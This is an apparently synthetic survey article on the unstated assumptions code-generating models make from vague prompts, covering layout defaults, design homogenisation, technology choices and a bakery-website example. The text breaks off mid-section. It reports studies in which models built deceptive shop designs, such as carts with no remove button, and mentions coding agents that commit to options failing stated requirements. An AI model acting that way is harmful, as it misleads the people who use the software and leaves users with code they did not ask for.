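# Assumptions that code-generating models make when a prompt is vague, and whether users notice or approve them

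## Vague requests and the assumptions that fill them

A code-generating model is a language model that writes software in response to a request in ordinary language, called the prompt. The user writes the prompt and receives the code, while end users, often different people, later use the software. Hardly any prompts, even long ones, specify everything the finished program has to do. For example, a user may ask for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target, without saying what should happen if no such pair exists. The model then chooses what the function does in that case, usually without mentioning it. Such a choice is an implicit assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code acts on it, and a different choice could also have been reasonable. A model's default is the choice it makes most often when prompts leave a point open.

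Software engineers worried about gaps in requirements long before language models existed. Research on how models fill those gaps is only a few years old, and its terminology is not yet standard.

### From a sentence to a program

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and selects one. Many current models write out some reasoning first, which may mention details the prompt left open, but nothing in the procedure forces a model to list those details before it commits to an answer.

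A coding agent puts the model in a loop. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the agent writing scripts, running them, installing packages and using the error logs to repair what broke. This loop is good at catching crashes, but a program that runs without crashing and does something the user never wanted produces no error log.

How much a model must assume also depends on the target language. An English sentence about a nurse can leave the nurse's gender open, while a language with grammatical gender makes the speaker pick one or add words to leave it open. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), which argues that programming languages will survive, uses this comparison for the step from words to formal notation. Code is stricter still, because a function has to do something specific, such as return an empty list or raise an error, and Python has no statement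 for doing whatever the user would prefer.

Their formal account shows where the gap lies. Let $M$ be the set of all possible programs. The user's task has explicit constraints $C_{exp}$, which the prompt states, and implicit constraints $C_{imp}$, which the user expects in this context and does not state. The acceptable programs are

$$[\![T]\!] = \{\, y \in M : c(y) = 1 \text{ for every } c \in C_{exp} \cup C_{imp} \,\}$$

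The prompt gives the model only the explicit constraints, $C_{exp}$. Typically, far more programs satisfy these than satisfy both these and the unstated constraints, which the model has to infer from context.

Inferring what a user wants from a vague prompt is hard because users leave details out for different reasons, and the prompt can be word for word the same in each case. Wagner and colleagues separate four possibilities. The user may have a definite outcome in mind and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. The user may have a latent preference that surfaces only when a result violates it. The user may delegate, trusting the other party's judgement while still regarding certain choices as unacceptable. Or the user may be indifferent.

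Longer prompts help only up to a point, and Wagner and colleagues prove a limit. Let $\sigma$ be the information, in bits, that must get from the user's intention into the output for the output to be acceptable. Conveying it in natural language takes at least $\sigma + \Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the overhead of describing one narrow domain in a general-purpose language. Writing the program directly takes $H + R$ bits, the information content of the program plus the redundancy of the programming language, regardless of how exacting the user is. Once $\sigma$ reaches $H + R - \Delta$, the prompt can no longer be shorter than the code. The theorem covers only length and does not account for the fact that most people cannot write code, so it does not locate the threshold for any real user. It does help explain why people keep sending short prompts, because much of the advantage of using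 natural language comes from being able to leave things out.

### Silence and double meaning

A prompt is underspecified, or vague, when several meaningfully different programs would satisfy it. The prompt may be ambiguous, meaning that its words have more than one reading, or it may omit a detail entirely. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, gave programmers a task with both problems. It asks for a function that suggests meeting times on a given day and requires the times to respect "typical working hours", which could reasonably mean nine to five or eight to six. The description doesn't specify whether the suggested times should come every quarter of an hour or every hour.

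*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of ambiguous and missing information. It takes 48 fully specified agent tasks and makes one kind of information vague or deletes it: the goal, the context, or the constraints on what the agent may do. In a file-counting task, the ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary instead of a line count, and the version with missing information named the input file but didn't say what to produce. Over 20,160 runs with five models, deleting information lowered the success rate more than making it vague did, for all three kinds. This is partly to be expected, because the evaluators judged every run against the original full task, including restrictions the agent had never seen, and a vague phrase still gives the agent a hint about what was removed.

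Papers define "ambiguity" and "underspecification" differently. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) treats underspecification as a generalisation of ambiguity and notes that writers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses "ambiguity" for inputs that allow several interpretations and "underspecificity" for missing context. The broader sense of underspecification suits software better, because in both cases the model has written one of several programs that would have fitted the request.

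Running the same prompt repeatedly does not reliably reveal that it is vague. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that different runs and different models resolve an ambiguous requirement in different ways, which would warn the user. But *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) documents cases where a model repeatedly chooses the same wrong interpretation, so consistent answers do not show that the prompt was clear.

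### Vibe coding and the stages it removes

On 2 February 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the term "vibe coding" on Twitter/X for a way of programming in which one can "forget that the code even exists". The programmer accepts every change without reading it and pastes error messages back to the model without comment. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, call the attitude behind this "material disengagement" because the programmer no longer works directly with the code.

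Later definitions of vibe coding differ mainly in how much they allow the user to read the code. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources and adopted a minimum definition: the user expresses intent mostly in natural language, and a model generates and revises the code. Their stricter version adds that line-by-line review is reduced or absent and that the user accepts or rejects the output mainly by its observed behaviour. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, also include judging code by running it in their definition. Their survey of 162 vibe coders drew equally on people without programming training, novices and professionals, so the practice is not confined to one kind of user. The stricter definition is more useful for studying assumptions, because it describes users who don't see a model's choice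 unless it shows on the screen. Real sessions do not fit this definition so neatly, since the programmers whom Sarkar and Drosos watched on video scanned code quickly, sometimes edited it by hand, and mixed vague directives with detailed technical instructions.

In older ways of building software, someone gathered requirements, someone turned them into a specification, and designers and programmers worked from that. At each handover, a person could ask what the previous one meant. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes the decisive step as a translation from the language of the world, where people have needs, into the language of the machine. Shaw argues that going straight from a natural-language request to running software skips the check that this translation is faithful. Onagh and Nayebi call the resulting risk "assumption injection", meaning that the model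 may fill gaps in the request without asking about them.

Programmers left details to the machine long before code-generating models existed. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) traces how they have handed over more and more detail since the 1940s, from patch cables to assembly language to SQL, in which a programmer describes the result wanted from a database and leaves the method to the system. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* adds that programmers have always relied on libraries whose code they rarely read, guessing at the behaviour from a sparse description. Code-generating models differ in what they decide and how. When a programmer writes x = 1 + 2, the system chooses where in memory to put the 3, which has almost no effect on the result. A model that builds a website makes choices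 that visitors will encounter, and it makes them by what Meske and colleagues call probabilistic inference, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules.

An experiment by Onagh and Nayebi gives some idea of how much the lost stages helped. They had 72 people with coursework in requirements engineering build one of two small Python programs with ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One third prompted as they pleased. Another third first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest also had to write down what must always hold, what the program must never do, and how it should treat edge cases and break ties. The light template cut failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, and the more demanding one cut them by 47.2%. The tests encoded the experimenters' own idea of plausible rules for the domain, so some "failures" may have been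 defensible choices that differed from theirs. Even allowing for that, filling in headings did little, and the large gain came when people had to decide the open points themselves.

### A definition and a login system

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a paper about a tool that lists a model's assumptions next to its code, defines the term exactly. Take a prompt $p$ and the code $c$ that a model produces from it. A proposition is an implicit assumption of the pair when three conditions hold:

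1. The prompt does not state it, because of ambiguity or underspecification.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would give meaningfully different code.

Wu counts the two versions as "meaningfully different" only if their observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude.

The paper's main example is the prompt "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." In a typical answer of fewer than a dozen lines, Wu finds five assumptions:

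- **Password hashing.** The code stores each password as an MD5 hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint. MD5 is old and broken. Bcrypt, which is deliberately slow and so much harder to attack by guessing, would have satisfied the prompt equally well.
- **Session token.** The token that proves a visitor has logged in is a plain random identifier with no signature and no expiry, so the code sets no time after which a stolen one stops working.
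- **Failure policy.** After three failed attempts the code raises a bare exception, without the structured error or status code that the rest of a website could act on.
- **Storage.** Sessions live in a Python dictionary in memory, and a restart logs everyone out.
- **Performance.** The code searches its records one by one, which gets slower as they multiply.

The obvious check, logging in with the right password, does not reveal any of these. Wu calls the outcome "working-but-wrong", meaning that the code runs and passes its tests but does not do what the user intended. How wrong it is depends on the user, since losing sessions on restart is fine in a classroom exercise but intolerable in a shop.

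The problem also appears in short programs. For the two-numbers request, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code and made four choices the prompt didn't ask for. The code returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, assumes that only one valid pair exists, returns an empty list when there is none, and uses extra memory to save time.

### Where the definition strains

Suppose the code sets a web page's headings in a serif font. The prompt did not ask for one, and another font would have satisfied it. The buttons and forms work the same way in either font, so if behaviour means what a program computes from its inputs, the font is not an assumption, although every visitor can see it. The MD5 hash passes Wu's test because two hash functions turn the same password into different strings, even though nobody logging in will ever see the difference. The slow search finds the same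 records as a fast one, so it qualifies only if running time counts as behaviour. For software with a screen, a better test would count anything that an end user, or whoever runs the software, could come to see or suffer from. The font would then be an assumption. Whether it matters is a separate question, which depends on whether this particular user has a latent preference about fonts or is indifferent to them.

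Any competent developer would make some choices the same way, such as hashing passwords instead of storing them in readable form. Read literally, the third condition still makes hashing an assumption, because a version with readable passwords also fits the words of the prompt and behaves differently. That reading stretches the term to cover nearly every line of code. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, makes a finer distinction between requirements stated in the prompt, requirements that follow from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the existing code, and incidental choices in a correct solution that the prompt leaves open. Only the incidental choices could reasonably have gone another way.

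The boundary is not sharp, as Yao and colleagues concede. In one of their cases, a task asks for output to go to a file whose name follows a colon, as in csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv. It is unclear whether the program should also handle file names that contain a colon. The reference solution does, but many of the agents' solutions do not, and the auditors attributed this to a defect in the prompt. The boundary also depends on whose competence sets the standard, because a user who has never programmed may not know that something every web developer takes for granted is a choice.

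A misread instruction can be either an assumption or a plain error. Shaw retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986. The rule for a computer controlling a chemical reactor was to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left the setting unchanged, and the reactor overheated. Both readings fit the words, so the programmers' reading was an assumption. If the rule had named the temperature, the same code would have been a plain error. Wu's first condition makes this distinction by requiring that the gap arise from ambiguity or underspecification. Without that requirement, every disobeyed instruction would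 count as an assumption, because the correct program is always an alternative that satisfies the prompt.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases where an agent considers an option that meets a stated requirement and then commits to one that does not. The proviso also excludes this behaviour, because the agent had a requirement to follow.

Invented facts are the oddest case. A model that builds a shop's website may print a phone number or founding year that nobody supplied. An invented phone number meets all three conditions: the prompt did not give it, the page displays it, and an empty field would have satisfied the request. Unlike a font, which is a matter of taste, a phone number can be wrong even if the user is happy with the page. Models can also invent facts when they describe code. Wu records a model that listed "tokens expire after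 1h" as an assumption of code that had no expiry logic, so that invention fails the second condition.

### Six categories, from short Python functions

Wu sorts assumptions into six categories, developed over three rounds of labelling on 30 code samples. The frequencies come from a benchmark with 180 tasks and 676 assumptions.

| Category | What it covers | Tasks with at least one | Assumptions |
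|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Format, encoding and limits of the input | 86% | 203 |
| Error policy | Exceptions, special return values, how failures spread | 81% | 166 |
| Performance | Choice of algorithm and data structure, caching | 76% | 151 |
| Data format | Type and structure of the output | 75% | 143 |
| Persistence | Where and how data is stored | 4% | 8 |
| Security | Login, cryptography, access control | 3% | 5 |

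Each task has two to five assumptions, with a mean of 3.8. The programs average 10.7 lines, so there is roughly one assumption for every three lines of code.

The figure of 3.8 deserves some caution because GPT-4o listed the assumptions for all 180 tasks, and people checked its list for only 30 of them. The other 150 tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python exercises. Wu wrote the 30 and deliberately left at least two meaningful design choices out of each, so for those tasks the finding that every program contains at least two assumptions is partly a result of the task design. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the list for these tasks. They removed two of 111 entries and agreed on the category in 88.3% of cases before discussing them. For the other 150, the narrow range may reflect how many items GPT-4o lists when asked as much as how many choices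 the code contains. All 13 persistence and security assumptions are in the 30 new tasks. Their low frequencies reflect the mix of tasks in the collection, and Wu warns against taking them as a sign of low importance.

A larger limit is the kind of program the taxonomy covers. A Python function that takes a list and returns a number has no page layout or wording to choose, and it seldom needs a framework, the ready-made code on which developers build an application. The taxonomy therefore has no category for these choices. Its "data format" category covers whether a function returns a position or a value, and would have to be stretched to cover whether a menu appears as a list or as a grid of photographs. Wu does not present the six categories as complete for other languages, larger codebases or other settings.

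The omission is serious for vibe coding because *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) describes applications with a graphical interface as a primary use of commercial platforms such as Replit and Lovable. Data analysis also involves unlisted choices. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings over the years, but the trends ran in opposite directions because one chart plotted the yearly mean and the other the yearly total.

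### A bakery website

The invented request "make a website for my bakery where people can order" shows how much falls outside the six categories. The word "order" is ambiguous, since it could mean paying online for delivery, reserving a loaf to collect, or sending an enquiry about a wedding cake. Nearly everything else is left unspecified. The table lists choices a model could plausibly make, not measured defaults.

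| Kind | Open point | A choice a model might make | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Structure | One long scrolling page | Separate pages for menu, orders and contact |
| Layout | Top of the page | A large photograph and a slogan | Today's bread and the opening hours |
| Layout | Menu | A grid of picture cards | A plain price list |
| Layout | Colours and fonts | Cream and brown, serif headings | The colours on the shop's sign |
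| Content | Products and prices | Croissants and sourdough at made-up prices | Empty entries for the owner to fill in |
| Content | Story and reviews | "Family-run since 1987", three happy customers | Nothing until the owner supplies it |
| Content | Allergens | No mention | A list for each product |
| Technology | Framework | React, a popular toolkit for interfaces | Plain HTML pages |
| Technology | Where orders go | The visitor's own browser | A database, with an email to the baker |
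| Technology | Payment | A checkout that only looks real | Cash on collection, or a card-payment service |
| Technology | Customer accounts | None | A login with stored addresses |

The assumption in one row can affect the others. If "order" means delivery, the site needs an address form, a delivery area and perhaps a fee, each of which raises further questions that the prompt didn't address. If it means collection, the site needs time slots instead.

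The row on where orders go would fall under persistence in Wu's categories, and it is the row most likely to produce working-but-wrong code. A customer places an order and sees a thank-you message and no error, but the order is saved only in the customer's browser and never reaches the baker. The owner would not think to mention other points, such as that cakes need two days' notice, the oven holds a limited number of loaves, and nobody can collect on a Monday because the shop is shut. Shaw calls such knowledge tacit context, meaning expectations so familiar to the client that they never get into the requirement.

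## Choices of layout, style and content

The choices in the bakery table were guesses. Several research groups have generated pages in bulk and looked at what models put on them. They have covered some choices much better than others, with decent counts for background colour and almost none for invented text.

### What ends up on the page

*Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (Sawicki, Leś and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 mock-ups that three models from January 2025 made of a support chat, a panel for a technical team and a manager's dashboard. The prompts listed functions and deliberately said little about looks. Most of the mock-ups had plain grey elements, one or two accent colours for the main buttons, and clear headers. The dashboards were blocks of tables and charts, mostly line and bar charts. These models are now old, and grey may simply suit office software.

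*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and more recent count, based on 201 descriptions of interactive scientific demonstrations. Each description specifies the controls and what they should do, but leaves the implementation to the model. GPT-5.4 gave its applications a light background in 97% of cases, compared with 58% to 74% for four other models and one agent. The others varied more even though Dai and colleagues ran most of them at their lowest randomness setting, which favours the most probable choice. GPT-5.4 has no such setting, so its near-uniform result came from its ordinary behaviour.

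In the same study, only 63 of 1,410 generated applications had a sidebar, although 51.1% of controls responded to user actions in those applications, against 38.1% in those without one. The usual layout was therefore not clearly the best choice. But adding a sidebar would not necessarily help, because, as the researchers acknowledge, better models may be the ones that choose sidebars.

*WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared pages that Claude Opus 5 made from more open-ended requests, with and without extra design guidance. Across 16 examples, ranging from a fitness app to a flame simulation, the researchers saw that the unguided model often used conventional dashboards, editors and "hero" layouts, which place a large headline in the middle of the first screen. This is their interpretation of a showcase they assembled, so it illustrates the tendency but doesn't measure it. None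 of these groups counted typefaces.

There is even less evidence on invented text. Most experiments either supply the content or ask for realistic filler, so they cannot measure how often a model makes up a founding year or a happy customer unprompted. They do show what the filler looks like. For example, in an experiment with shop components, discussed below, models listed products with high ratings but didn't give the number of reviewers. Models can also make an assumption by leaving text out. In the same experiment, more than 66% of the membership sign-up forms that collected personal details had no privacy notice.

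### How alike the pages are

To say that generated pages look the same, one needs a measure of sameness. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, wrote 100 webpage briefs with an AI's help, each with its text and images supplied, and had a model build ten pages from each. Because the content was fixed, the pages could differ only in design. They then computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of the $n$ pages, with 1 for identical pages, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is

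$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Ten identical pages score 1, and ten completely different pages score 10. Five copies each of two completely different pages score 2.

On screenshots, GPT-5.5 scored 2.45 and Kimi K2.6 scored 3.15, which means that ten attempts at a page contain about two or three designs' worth of variety. Both models scored lower on page structure alone, with the content removed. The estimate of variety is rough because it depends on how a separate image model judges similarity, and nobody had ten human designers work from the same briefs for comparison.

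The models can score higher when they are told which design attributes to use. Triaridis and colleagues extracted design attributes from a collection of webpages, drew a random combination for each new page, and told the model to follow it. GPT-5.5's score on screenshots rose to between 3.46 and 4.12, depending on which of two collections was used. Kimi K2.6's score rose to 4.08 with one collection but barely changed with the other.

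Different tools also produce similar designs. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 design tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt, all with default settings, and compared the 120 interfaces. Overall appearance and layout differed little between tools, while colours varied more. Some of this similarity comes from the task, because any booking form needs dates and a button. Still, switching tools seems unlikely to change the layout much.

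All such comparisons call for caution, because embedding similarity, which reduces a comparison of two texts to one number, can overstate how alike different models are (Qiu, 2026). *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* examined written answers from 18 models and found that between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more similar to each other, but not to other models' answers. The study covered prose, not webpages. If the pattern carries over, a user who sticks with one model would see more repetition than someone browsing the web at large.

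### A Japanese shop with a global look

In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (March 2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues make the fullest argument that vibe coding narrows web design. They call the drift towards one dominant style "design homogenisation". They reviewed 13 academic papers and 50 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources. One author also spent a week building websites with six tools: ChatGPT Canvas, Gemini Canvas, Claude Artifacts, Lovable, v0 and Replit.

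The main example is a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a minimalist page with a lot of white space, although earlier research associates Japanese web design with information-dense pages. The models' explanations attributed the sparse layout to a Japanese cultural preference. This makes the assumption harder to notice, because a user who doesn't know Japanese websites would take the explanation as a sign that the layout was based on knowledge of the culture.

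The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. A particular Japanese retailer might well want a sparse page. Shin and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical café in São Paulo that gets the muted colours of a fashionable Western coffee shop. Their work is a review and a walkthrough, so it doesn't measure outcomes across many sites or countries. It is most useful for explaining why a user might not resist. A polished page appears within seconds, and an inexperienced user may lack the confidence or vocabulary to ask for a different one. For this reason, they propose deliberately adding friction to the process.

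Models also make assumptions about groups within a country. Sawicki and colleagues asked for one chat interface for a student and another for a senior academic. The student's version had bright colours, small text and the label "EN/PL" for switching languages, while the academic's had muted colours, large text and "English/Polish". The model assumed these preferences from the audience given in the prompt. The stereotypes are sensible, but a student with poor eyesight would be better served by the larger text.

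### Where the defaults come from

The usual explanation is that models reproduce whatever was common on the web pages in their training data. Many of those pages use a CSS framework such as Bootstrap or Tailwind CSS, which provides ready-made rules for a page's appearance. Many web developers regard a purple gradient as the mark of a generated page and trace it to Tailwind's example colours. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. The finding by Imteyaz and colleagues that colours vary more than layouts also suggests that models repeat any one colour scheme less consistently than they repeat the arrangement of the page.

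Frameworks made websites more alike before language models could write them. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goree and others, which found that differences in layout between websites shrank by over 30% after 2007, largely because sites adopted shared libraries such as Bootstrap. Shin and colleagues argue that models trained on these websites will lean towards the same patterns and leave out the small departures that human designers used to add, but they do not test either claim.

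Common patterns in the training data can explain which option a model chooses most often, but not why it chooses that option so consistently. If 70% of websites had light backgrounds, a model that matched that proportion would choose a light background about 70% of the time, not 97%. In a simpler experiment, Triaridis and colleagues found that giving a model varied examples did little to make its output more varied. They had the model write weather reports for ten cities and measured how many of the real combinations of weather appeared. It covered 21% of them from the prompt alone and 24% when it was given the entire collection of example reports.

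Triaridis and colleagues attribute the narrower range partly to a later stage of training, in which developers reward outputs that score well. This would fit the I-WebGenBench figures, in which the share of light backgrounds ranged from 58% to 97% across models that presumably learned from much the same web. Differences in later training could produce that spread, but so could other differences between the companies' methods.

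An experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same 10,000 website requests. One copy learned from pages that another model had built from the requests alone. The other learned from pages built from the requests plus design techniques that the researchers had extracted from real websites. Both copies then received only bare requests. The second copy scored higher on aesthetics (94.8 against 92.6 out of 100) and on interactive behaviour (70.1 against 68.1). So training examples change what a model builds when the prompt says nothing about design. The scores measure quality, not resemblance to any framework, so the experiment supports the general explanation but doesn't establish where purple gradients come from.

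### Leaving the palette open

WebViSE, a system that Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, also restricts colour choices. It finds design techniques that suit a request and writes them up as extra visual requirements, which a model reviews before they reach the model that builds the site. The reviewer must treat any named palette that the request did not call for as an error and remove it. It must not replace an unrequested dark theme with beige, cream, ivory or another supposedly safe choice. If neither the request nor its subject needs particular colours, the extra requirements may only cover what the colours must do, such as keeping the writing legible.

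The rule suggests that near-black and beige pages were both common, since people rarely write such a specific ban unless a problem keeps coming up. The imaginary bakery's cream and brown would have been a typical case. This evidence is only indirect, and Sun and colleagues did not test the colour rule separately. Even if the rule stops one model from adding colours to the requirements, the page still needs some, so the model that builds the site picks them by its own default.

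Another instruction covers tools whose users create something visual, such as a poster generator. Unless the request fixes one style, the reviewer must ask for several distinct styles or adjustable settings with a live preview, which leaves the choice to the end user.

### Whose interests the page serves

When a user asks for a membership form without saying whether it should favour the shop or the customer, the model also has to make that choice, and the result can hurt the people who use the page. Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, steer people into actions that benefit the company at their expense. For example, a page may make a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel.

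*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), presented for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, looked for such designs in 1,296 generated shop components. The first of its two studies covered 15 kinds of component, from search panels to cancellation pages. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) made each kind six times under each of three kinds of prompt, 1,080 components in total, and had to explain their design choices. Designers then labelled every component, and a pattern counted only if at least two of them agreed on it.

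At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the components, including all 72 banners advertising deals and 95.8% of membership sign-ups, but only 5.6% of search panels. Among the models, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 60.7%.

The definition of "deceptive" here is fairly broad. The largest group, with 226 instances, used colour to influence people, such as a red button described in the model's output as creating urgency, which many people would call ordinary marketing. Other cases are harder to defend, such as shopping carts with no way to remove an item, sign-up windows with no close button, and cancellation pages that let members pause their membership but not end it.

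The basic instructions also told the models to make each component closely resemble a real shopping site, and many such sites contain dark patterns. The 52.5% rate under the baseline prompt therefore doesn't quite measure what models do when a prompt says nothing about style. But the models did not simply copy real shops. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping sites, where 91% of deceptive designs relied on social pressure or psychological biases, for example by warning of low stock. Among the deceptive designs in the generated components, only 14% did so, while 63% manipulated the visual layout. Part of the gap may come from studying isolated components, which have little room for messages about other customers.

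Other versions of the prompts put either the business's or the users' interests first. The business version set goals such as maximising sales, conversion, order size and time on the site. It did not mention deception, but the share of components with a deceptive design rose from 52.5% to 68.3%, a statistically significant increase. With the user version, which listed seven usability principles such as clear feedback and consistency, the share fell to 46.7%, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

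The second study used three more prompts on six of the components and two of the models, adding 216 components. The right-hand column of the table covers only those six components and two models, so the figures in its first and third rows differ from those in the main study.

| Prompt emphasis | First study | Six components, two models |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business interests | 68.3% | not reported |
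| Usability | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| "Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns" (paraphrased) | not tested | 48.6% |
| Definitions of deceptive design to avoid | not tested | 45.8% |
| Human values | not tested | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt, which has twelve rules on matters such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy, had the lowest rate of deceptive components. In response to the rule on consent, for instance, a model labelled a button "View Details" where it might have written "Buy Now". However, the differences between the five prompts in the right-hand column were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and all of the improvement over the baseline came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 deceptive components to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. The prompt is promising, but 72 components per condition are too few to show that it works, and none of the four models is newer than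 2025.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to complete vibe-coding tools. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research statement published in June 2026, Lin proposes an audit of 600 designs to find out. The audit would give neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative prompts to coding agents such as Cursor, visual generators such as v0 and low-code builders such as Framer AI. Its severity score would weight a hidden charge more heavily than a nagging message. Lin reports no results, so the effect of a business-oriented prompt on a whole website is still unknown.

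### When a default is good enough

Most of these defaults are arguably decent design, and they may serve a user with no preference well. In *Generative UI* (2026), raters preferred a generated interface to an ordinary formatted text answer in 82.8% of comparisons, and to the top Google result in 90%. The experts in Sawicki and colleagues' study found the layouts well structured even in early 2025. Making a design different does not necessarily improve it. When Sun and colleagues added four randomly chosen design techniques to each request, scores for static presentation fell by about 15 points out of 100. Visitors know where to find the menu on a conventional page, and an amateur's original layout could easily be worse.

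But users could get better designs than the defaults. In the same comparisons, raters chose the generated interface only 35.3% of the time when the alternative was a website a human expert had made for the same prompt. In blind comparisons, raters preferred WebViSE's pages to the plain defaults for all seven models tested, by 12 to 34 percentage points. Good default design would also adapt to hints about the audience, but the tools that Imteyaz and colleagues tested recognised only about half of the design principles that the prompts implied.

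Variety need not lower quality either. Triaridis and colleagues had an agent running GPT-6 Astra design a folding chair 20 times, and the chairs came out much alike, with an average quality score of 82 out of 100. Telling the agent to make each chair different from the last increased variety but lowered the average to 71. Giving it attributes sampled from real chairs produced the most varied set, which averaged 84. Another AI graded the chairs, and the findings may not apply to websites, but they suggest that the agent's usual design was one of many good options.

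How well a default serves a user also depends on why they did not specify a choice. Wagner and colleagues observed that a user with no preference can write the same prompt as one who has not yet discovered theirs. A standard font and a light background are fine for the first user, and asking about them would waste time. The second may discover a preference only after seeing the page, or seeing the same page on a competitor's site. This distinction does not settle whether a user who keeps a default has approved it.

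The objection is weakest for deceptive design, because such design harms the site's users rather than the person who writes the prompt. A shop owner may have no opinion about the cancellation page, but customers who try to cancel will.

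## Choices of technology, data and security

The model also chooses the bakery website's programming language, the libraries (packages of ready-made code) it depends on, what its database stores about each customer, and who else can read those records. Unlike the site's colours and invented reviews, these choices are not visible on the page.

These choices are also harder to undo than a button's colour, which is set in a line or two that no other code depends on. Every page that saves or shows an order depends on the database, which soon holds real orders as well. If the site stored only the total price of each order, the owner can add a field for the individual loaves later, but nobody can fill it in for last month's customers. Loose access rules are worse, because tightening them does not retrieve what strangers have already copied.

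Coding agents have made some of these reversals easier. Willison (2026), who blogs about such agents, met someone whose company had just used them to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that covers both. An agent can rewrite code by reading the old version, but moving live data and accounts to another service still takes manual work. Dreamlit (2026), which offers a tool for moving data out of the app builder Lovable, notes that Lovable has no one-click way to transfer its built-in database to an account the user owns.

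### Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, first posted in March 2025) examined which technologies models choose when a request names none. It tested eight models on exercises from published benchmarks and on writing the opening code of new projects. The models are now old: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM.

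On the benchmarks, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems, which is not very surprising, since Python suits most short exercises. For the second scenario, the researchers therefore picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react with very little delay. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models used Python most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly used Java.

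Some of these choices are more defensible than the 58% suggests, because "initial code" could reasonably mean a quick prototype, which is easy to write in Python. But when Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the same five projects, the models did not recommend Python. A model's first choice matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations of model and project.

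The models also tended to choose established libraries. Flask, a web framework from 2010, appeared in 88% of the responses for a web server, and the newer FastAPI in 9%. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 benchmark exercises whose reference solutions do not use it. The instructions required some external library, which probably inflated that number, although the models had similar preferences under other wordings. A popular library is often a sensible default, since it has more documentation and more maintainers, but it may not suit users with unusual needs that they did not know they had to mention.

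As with the light backgrounds, the models pick the common option more often than its popularity alone would explain. Twist and colleagues point out that Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub, the main public host of code, only in 2024. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they assemble training data or in later stages of training.

### Databases and services in 2026

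The company Amplifying has more recent figures for coding agents. It sells private versions of its benchmarks to makers of developer tools, so it has an interest in showing that an agent's defaults matter, but its public counts are simple to interpret. For *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Amplifying ran Claude Code with the model Fable 5 in four starter projects. The prompts asked for things like "add caching" (storing results so that a program need not compute them again) and never named a tool. The 810 responses contained 761 identifiable choices across 20 categories. The table compares some of them with choices that Ong and Vikati (2026) collected from three older Claude models in February for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*.

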